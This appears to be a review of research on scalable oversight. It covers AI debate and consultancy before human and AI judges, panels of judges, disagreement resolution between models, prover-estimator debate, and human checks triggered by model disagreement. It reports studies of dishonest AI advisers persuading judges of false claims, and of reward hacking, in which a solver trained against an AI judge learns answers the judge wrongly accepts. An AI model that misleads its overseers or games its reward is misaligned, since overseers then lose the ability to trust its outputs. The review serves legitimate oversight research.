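### Judges who cannot see the source

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters read a science fiction story that the judge could not see. One debater argued for the right answer to a question about the story, and the other argued for a wrong answer. Both could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, the researchers devised consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs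 Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with stronger AI debaters.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Right without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
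| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Some of these judgements were worse than their accuracy suggests. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. A judge who gives it 50% scores −1, and one who gives it only 2% scores about −5.6. Judges who heard two copies of GPT-4 debate picked the right answer 78% of the time, but their average gain on this measure was 0.00 per round, because their confident mistakes lowered their scores as much as their right answers raised them. When people debated, the average gain was 0.09 per round.

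The expected calibration error was 0.11 after debates between people and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other three conditions. Even after debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, but they tended to be underconfident. When they only read a debate, 65% of their judgements had a confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of those were right. Since about 88% of all the judgements were right, about 77% of those with a confidence below 75% must have been right. Selecting more persuasive speeches made judges of debates more accurate and judges of consultants less accurate, as we would expect if the claim about lies were true.

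The genuine quotations may explain much of this success. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, therefore added questions on mathematics, science and logic that involved no hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before AI judges, most of them weaker models. The judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task.

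Debate had a clear advantage over a judge answering alone only when the judge could not see the source, and even then most judges would have done better by reading it. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI system chose which answer to argue for. Judges tended to accept a consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

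### People who already had an opinion

In the experiments with hidden stories, nearly all the judges started out undecided. A team led from Buenos Aires tested people who often began with a mistaken belief (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten subjects such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

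Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, argued for the two claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants first said what they believed about the general subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and the researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific claims, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. The full study covers 507 people in five experiments and more than 75,000 judgements by AI models.

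| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate, then a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |

The gain after debate was statistically significant, but it comes from just 23 people who changed their answers, 19 to the right claim and 4 to the wrong one. A rough 95% range for the gain is 7 to 26 points. The final accuracy of 57.6% is close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. Because participants started below 50%, choosing their second answers by coin toss would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points.

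The way the judges changed their answers is better evidence that the debates helped. Judges choosing at random would have abandoned about half of their correct answers, but these judges abandoned only 4 of 38.

Listeners' confidence rose more after consultancy than after debate. They rated it on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 68 does not mean a 68% chance of being right, and the table cannot show how well calibrated they were. But the 16-point rise after consultancy was unjustified, because accuracy fell slightly.

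The people in the bottom row read a debate about one claim, then answered a question about another claim on the same subject. The Buenos Aires team suggests that the benefit carried over, because these people ended up about as accurate as those who were asked about the claim debated in their reading. But the gain was not significant, and the difference in final accuracy between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

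### Correcting mistakes without losing right answers

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), tested judges with stronger prior beliefs. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. After debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in each group. After consultancy, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

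The two studies' results are more similar than their headline figures suggest. The table shows judges whose first answer was right separately from those whose first answer was wrong, using the studies' reported switching rates.

| Judges | Procedure | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires study | Debate | 11% | 35% |
| Buenos Aires study | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |
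| COVID-19, mainstream views | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| COVID-19, sceptics | Debate | 17% | 46% |
| COVID-19, sceptics | Consultancy | 25% | 49% |

Debate helped people keep more of their right answers than consultancy did, presumably because a debater was there to defend those answers, but it did not correct more mistakes. Except among the sceptics, a lone consultant talked people out of right answers almost as easily as out of wrong ones.

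*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure, a single AI persuader was as successful with false claims as with true ones. It was less successful with a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth, but people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

There is some evidence that lies are harder to defend than the truth when the liar faces an opponent, but much less when the liar speaks alone.

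These rates also imply that debate can make judges less accurate when they start out well informed. If people abandon 11% of their right answers and correct 35% of their wrong ones, a group that starts at 41% accuracy ends at about 58%, but a group that starts at 90% falls to about 84%. The break-even point is about 77%. Real experts would probably keep more of their right answers, so this figure is only a guide. Still, the 16-point gain depends on the researchers' choice of obscure subjects and evenly balanced beliefs, and would not carry over to judges who mostly know the answer.

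Consultancy looks bad partly because the consultant is wrong half of the time by design. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If they responded the same way to a consultant who was right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time, compared with 70% after debate. Debate helps an overseer mainly when the adviser may be wrong or dishonest on the question at hand, which are the cases Irving and colleagues designed it for.

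### Which judgements to rely on

An overseer who cannot check every judgement might accept only the confident ones. When the Buenos Aires team pooled the judgements of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right. The share rose to 74% among judgements with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75% among those at 85 or above. Judgements at 85 or above made up 27.6% of the total, so about 56% of the rest must have been right. Confidence therefore helped to identify right answers, but a quarter of the most confident judgements were wrong.

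The same cut-off of 75 gave 94% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Their judges had genuine quotations and weeks of practice, while the people in the Buenos Aires study read a single debate of at most 600 words. An overseer who assumed 94% accuracy for a debate without checkable evidence would accept many more errors than expected.

People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, but the difference was not significant. The COVID-19 experiment showed a similar pattern. After debate, judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with strong confidence, which are the errors an overseer would most like to correct.

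Judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong became more confident in their mistakes both after debate and after consultancy, in which they heard only one AI. Their confidence rose by 10 points after debate and by 20 after consultancy.

In the Buenos Aires study, accuracy rose most among people with a mistaken belief about the general subject, from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among those with the right belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, and people who start at 20% have more room to improve. Most people with the mistaken belief still preferred the false claim after hearing a model explain what was wrong with it.

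The debates were easier to judge than some that an overseer would face. The claims were simple facts rather than results of long reasoning, and the researchers wrote them without an expert check. The researchers also required the false side to stick to a false picture of the whole subject, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A debater free to choose its lies might pick ones that are harder to expose. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, and training might improve the liar as much as the honest side.

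### AI models as judges

People are too slow to judge every output, so developers would like weaker AI models to do it. The Buenos Aires team had eight models from 2024 and 2025 judge the same debates. The table shows the five commercial models, which each made between 190 and 198 judgements without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Average confidence after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
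|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 87 | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 97 | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 95 | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 90 | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 85 | 10% | 18% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss narrowly missed significance. Claude abandoned right answers at about the same rate as people did, but it started with twice as many, which is the main reason its accuracy fell while theirs rose. Consultancy also lowered Claude's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

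Average confidence changed by no more than about 1.4 points for any of the five models, although accuracy rose or fell by up to six points. Claude's average confidence was within a point of its accuracy before the debates and nearly six points above it afterwards.

The judge models probably had most of the facts already, so the debaters could add little. According to the Buenos Aires paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues' results also fit this finding.

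The three small open models were less accurate after debate. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, while its confidence stayed above 93. Much of the drop came from a bias toward whichever argument it read first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when the false side did. Llama 3.1 8B had the same bias, with corresponding figures of 83.3% and 42.4%. A simple safeguard is to show such a judge each debate in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

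To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers prompted some models to hold a right or wrong view of the general subject. Claude Sonnet 4 then polarized slightly, as the students in the capital punishment experiment said they had. With the right view, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, and with the wrong view it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Neither change was significant, but copies of Claude that judged debates on panels moved in the same directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not polarize, and its accuracy with the wrong view rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

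In the panels, the judges' confidence followed the view in the prompt more closely than the truth. Among judges with the right view, the AUROC of their confidence after the debate was between 0.83 and 0.89. Among judges with the wrong view, it was between 0.10 and 0.37, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. An overseer who tested such a judge only on subjects the judge understood would conclude that its confidence was an excellent guide to whether it was right.

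A model that keeps to a view in its prompt may only be following instructions, and these prompts also told it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Rahman and colleagues used a similar method but got different results. GPT-4o judges given the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without this information.

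### Panels of judges

An overseer could also ask several judges and take a vote. The Buenos Aires team simulated this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains from the debate were significant, but weighted voting was right in only two more groups than simple majority voting.

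The vote gained 19 points although the individuals in these groups gained only 13. Majority rule alone can produce the difference. If three people are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, their majority vote is right less often than a single judge when p is under 50% and more often when p is over 50%. When individual accuracy rises from 45.4% to 58.4%, majority accuracy should rise from 43.1% to 62.5%, as it did here. Voting therefore helps once a debate has made the typical judge better than chance, and lowers accuracy if it has not. The groups reused answers from the other experiments, so their results are not separate evidence that debate works.

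In another experiment, people who discussed a debate after reading it became more confident but no more accurate. The 127 participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence rose from 56 to 66 and then to 71. Heath and Gonzalez found a similar pattern when people talked over their decisions.

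Neither voting nor reaching a consensus made panels of AI judges much more accurate. Each panel had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, split so that either the right or the wrong view had a majority of one. With three copies, a vote was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

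Discussion within these panels mostly produced conformity. In panels of three that did not have to agree, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, and a copy in the majority 8% of the time. Copies in the minority changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% versus 18% in panels of three, and 17% versus 9% in panels of seven). The researchers suggest that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones when both sides are otherwise equal, which would count against Irving and colleagues' central claim. But the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the copies may instead have held wrong views more firmly.

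Panels that mixed five different models showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, minorities gave in to the majority 28% of the time when they were wrong and 11% when they were right, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These results cannot be credited to mixing the models alone, because the researchers also gave these judges different demographic backgrounds, and the mixed panels were more accurate even before discussion. The judges' confidence after discussion still only weakly predicted who was right, with an AUROC of about 0.6. In panels of copies of one model, the AUROC was just below the 0.5 expected by chance, so an overseer would have learned nothing from the judges' confidence.

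## Oversight designs that use disagreement

An overseer with two AI models could have them debate before a judge or work out together why their answers differ. One model could also estimate how likely each step of the other's argument is to be right, or a person could check only the answers on which the models disagree. These designs differ in whether the models already disagree or are assigned opposing sides, and in whose confidence has to be reliable.

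| Design | Kind of disagreement | Whose calibration matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Judged debate | Usually assigned | The judge's |
| Two models look for the source of their disagreement | Found | The two models', because the judge nearly always accepts what they agree on |
| One model breaks up a claim and the other gives each part a probability | Assigned by role | The model that gives the probabilities |
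| A critic attacks a model's answers during training | Assigned by the reward | The judge's |
| A person checks answers on which models differ | Found | The overseer's, when deciding how far to trust agreement |
| The system keeps several views on a value question | Found among people, often imitated by models | Nobody's in the usual sense, because there is no right answer |

### Looking for the source of a disagreement

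In a debate with fixed sides, a weak judge has to choose between two arguments it may not understand. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the models change their positions instead. They took the idea from human mediation, but they use a prompt rather than a separate mediator to instruct the two models on how to examine their disagreement.

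The two models answer separately, and the procedure begins only if their answers differ. Each model then reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it picks the side with the stronger argument or calls it a tie. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The models do this up to five times and stop as soon as they agree. A weaker model then reads their latest answers and reasoning and acts as judge. It may reject an answer that both models support.

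The aim is to find the crux, the step or assumption that accounts for the disagreement. One question asked for a way to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 found (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o relied on 3 × 7 + 3, which also makes 24 but leaves out one 7. A judge that could not solve the puzzle could still check whether each answer used all four numbers.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, using two pairs of models. They kept only questions that exactly one model in the pair had answered correctly, so choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%. One pair was GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, two open models from 2025. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives average accuracy.

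| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judged debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than chance, and disagreement resolution beat it in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, test and judge. But an overseer who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better by always taking its first answer. The researchers also ran a version in which each model initially answered about half of the questions correctly, so always siding with one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution then averaged 59% and debate 42%, which suggests the exchange helped the models find the right answer.

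For GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with stronger ones.

### Agreeing on a mistake

Models that cooperate can persuade each other of a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. No model then defends the right answer, so the judge sees only a consensus. In these tests, the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy implies that the agreed answer was right about 60% of the time for GPT-4o and Claude and about 70% of the time for GLM and Kimi. An overseer who treated their agreement as settling the question would be badly overconfident.

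The experiment also left out questions on which both models began with the same mistake. In practice, the procedure would never start on those questions, because the models would have no disagreement to resolve.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the method works best when the models are well calibrated. They measured calibration by counting low, medium and high confidence as 25%, 50% and 75% and calculating the squared error. The error was about 0.1 when a model kept or adopted the right answer and about 0.5 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. However, a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, and GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54. These scores are therefore little evidence of how well calibrated the models were, except that they were often just as confident when they were wrong.

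The method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the right answer. Jiang and colleagues say a dishonest model would be as much of a problem in debate, but a debater with a fixed side at least cannot be talked out of defending the truth. When they told one model to seek agreement or to resist it, accuracy on one benchmark changed by less than a point. This was a mild test of the assumption, since a model given either instruction may still be trying to answer correctly.

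*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found that an overseer cannot save effort by asking a model in advance what a disagreement would be about. Models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events many times each, and the study compared pairs of forecasts to see which assumptions differed. On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted that the crux would be whether the airline had enough cash, but the forecasts differed on matters such as how much weight to give a rival's recent bankruptcy. Overall, the predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle of the two lists would have. Reading a single forecast helped but missed many of the cruxes, so a design of this kind needs several answers that really differ.

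Models can also oppose each other first and cooperate later. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) describes a system in which a moderator tells two models to challenge each other aggressively, then tells them to build on what they agree about once their views stop changing. The moderator also filters out arguments with weak evidence. On 1,500 medical cases, pairs of 2024 models were 3.7 points more accurate with this system than in a debate that stayed equally adversarial throughout. The expected calibration error of their pooled answer was 0.081. Removing the evidence filter raised this error by 0.040 and lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, so the filter may matter as much as the shift from opposition to cooperation.

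### Giving each part of an argument a probability

A debater may know that an argument is false but be unable to show which step is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She and her opponent, Bob, can both learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but cannot tell which to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

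*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, who can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that part into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach something that a human can check.

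In the final check, if Bob's probability is p and Alice says it is too low, she gains 1 − p if the part is true and loses p if it is false. If she says it is too high, she loses 1 − p if the part is true and gains p if it is false. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. Earlier rounds use the same scoring, but compare Bob's probability with the one implied by his own estimates for the smaller parts.

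Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true, while giving no chance to all ten being true at once. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob is perfectly calibrated about the parts, but his probabilities don't distinguish the false part from the true ones. Alice cannot benefit from hiding a flaw she cannot find herself.

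Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability. If she can't gain by catching errors in his later estimates, her best strategy is to give answers that are likely to be true.

The paper proves that an honest Alice can expect a positive reward whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable. It also proves that Bob can respond to any strategy of Alice's in a way that limits her average reward to a fixed amount times her share of correct answers, plus a small margin. Bob needs more computation than Alice to do this, but not vastly more if each step has only a few parts. So if training reaches an equilibrium, where Alice plays the strategy that does best against Bob's best response, she answers nearly all questions correctly.

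An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could leave no confidence in the conclusion.

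If Alice can give no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, because it cannot distinguish unstable arguments from false ones. It therefore risks losing useful answers rather than accepting bad ones. The original 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the corrected July 2026 version.

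The proof does not show that ordinary training will reach the equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both roles using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. They trained the estimator directly on its Brier score, but the score fluctuated and did not reliably improve. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

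Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the models can learn, and say the models' small size is not the whole explanation. But their prover often produced parts that had little to do with the claim it was supposed to break up, so the experiment hardly tested the protocol. A fairer test would use a larger model that can break up a claim sensibly.

### Training a model against a critic

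Developers can also use debate during training. When an AI judge supplies the rewards, a model may learn to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts, so that its reward rises while its accuracy falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose comments the judge read before voting. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

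Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. Adding a critic raised accuracy to 74.7% and kept it near that level. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the earlier peak. Preventing the decline matters more than the two extra points, because without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

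With a critic, the judge's verdicts also remained a better guide to which solutions were right. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. It measures something closer to discrimination than to calibration, since it scores verdicts, not stated probabilities.

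Training rewarded the critic only for voting against the solver, even though one prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. As a result, the critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did so later. The incentive also overrode an instruction to the solver to give wrong answers, and training brought the solver back to about the same peak accuracy. That doesn't show that training would correct a model with a harmful goal of its own, which may be harder to remove than an instruction.

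The researchers had to adjust the game to keep it balanced. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every time, so they limited its comments to between 50 and 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error. A much weaker judge also needed to see a rebuttal from the solver. In another test, the researchers used the right answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. It could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

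The benefit may not carry over to other settings. In a similar experiment with a smaller open model and easier problems, Wells and co-authors (2026) found that accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse, according to Kenton and colleagues. Both experiments used mathematics, where answers are easy to check. On open-ended tasks, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound criticism from one that is merely plausible.

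### Calling a human when models disagree

An overseer with limited time could have two models answer every question and check only the questions where their answers differ. If the questions are yes-or-no and the overseer's checks are always right, the only errors left are those that both models make.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong together 6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
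| Models disagree, so a person checks | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, so nobody checks | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

When the models share more errors, they disagree less, so the person has less to check and more mistakes get through. An overseer would therefore be wrong to take the low rate of disagreement as a sign of quality. The right-hand column uses an error correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues found for the three leading models they tested.

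Disagreement is still a good way to choose what to check. In both columns, a given model is wrong on half of the flagged questions, compared with a tenth of all questions. Agreement is weaker evidence. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, a 2026 audit, also uses disagreement between models to build a review queue and holds that agreement is not enough to close a case.

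The check catches more errors when questions have more possible answers, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, relies on this. It calculates that the chance of an unnoticed error is at most the product of the two error rates, but this holds only if the errors are independent. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected by chance. At those rates, 38 to 44 of the 60 shared failures in the example would still go unnoticed.

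Making the models more accurate may not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two conventional classifiers, not language models, that rated the severity of 82,332 records of network activity. Each was wrong slightly less than 20% of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent, and 57% of the combined system's errors occurred where they agreed. When the researchers strengthened one classifier, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% and a larger share of the errors went unflagged.

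A second warning sign can catch some of these cases. McDonnell and colleagues also sent a record for review if both classifiers called it normal but their probabilities were uncertain. This sent another 6.8% of the records to human reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the share of records rated less severe than they really were would fall from 2.2% to 1.7%.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes another check, which runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the answer's words are under that second model. This can flag errors the first model made with high confidence, but not errors the second model would also have made.

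An overseer can also check a small share of the agreed answers. In the 1,000-question example, a random sample of 200 agreed answers would contain about 2 errors if the models' errors were independent and about 13 if the models shared errors.

### Keeping disagreement on value questions

People who know the same facts may still disagree because they weigh values differently, and there may then be no right answer to measure confidence against. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the majority's view as the right answer in such cases.

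Suppose 60 out of 100 people would leave a post online and 40 would remove it. A model that gives "leave it" a 60% probability matches their opinions exactly. But if the majority's answer is always counted as correct, that model is 40 points underconfident on posts like this one, and a model that gives it 100% is perfectly calibrated. Baan and colleagues instead compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of people's answers on each item.

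In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that AI developers lose knowledge when they reduce people's judgements to a majority label. The minority may include the people who know most about the subject. For example, some systems wrongly mark posts in African American English as toxic more often than other posts. Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to record disagreements and the reasons for them, on factual tasks as well as ethical ones. They defend only relevant disagreements, since others do not improve a judgement.

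*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) turns this idea into rules for moderating online content. Five copies of one model decide whether to keep or remove a post, each with instructions to focus on a different concern, such as harm, free expression or the law. The system compares their decisions and their reasons. If the copies give similar reasons but reach different decisions, the system treats this as a sign that they understand the post in the same way but weigh values differently, and a human decides. Wawer and Chudziak compared the rules' results with how much people had disagreed about 600 posts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

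| Models' reasons | Models' decisions | What the system does | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Accepts the decision and keeps the different explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Same | Accepts the decision | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Different | Looks for more context | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Different | Asks a human | 76 | 0.78 |

People disagreed more about posts that divided the models, so the models' disagreement gave some information about human opinion. But the scores of 0.75 and 0.78 are too close to give much reason for treating those two groups differently. People also disagreed a good deal about the posts with a score of 0.64, which the system would decide automatically, although there were only 24 of them. When the researchers used the categories to flag the most disputed posts, 40% of the flags were correct, compared with 33% for random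 flagging.

Assigned perspectives may be part of the problem, since five prompts to one model are a poor substitute for people who hold different values. In human groups too, role-played dissent has worked less well than real dissent. Even with better evidence about what people think, someone has to decide whether the post stays up. With a record of the disagreement, that person can see that the decision is contested and why, which a single label or an average confidence score would hide.
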